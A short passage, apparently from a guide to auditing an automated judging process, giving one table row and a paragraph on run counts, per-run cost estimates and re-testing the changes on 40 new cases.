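| Results differ, call missing | 3 | Apply the same block and decide these cases again |

The audit takes 622 runs, including 320 for the baseline and 102 for the follow-up. At Mehta's estimate of 1 to 5 cents per run, it costs $6 to $31, probably less than the tester's time. After making the changes, the tester repeats the audit on 40 new cases, because success on the old ones might show only that these faults are gone.
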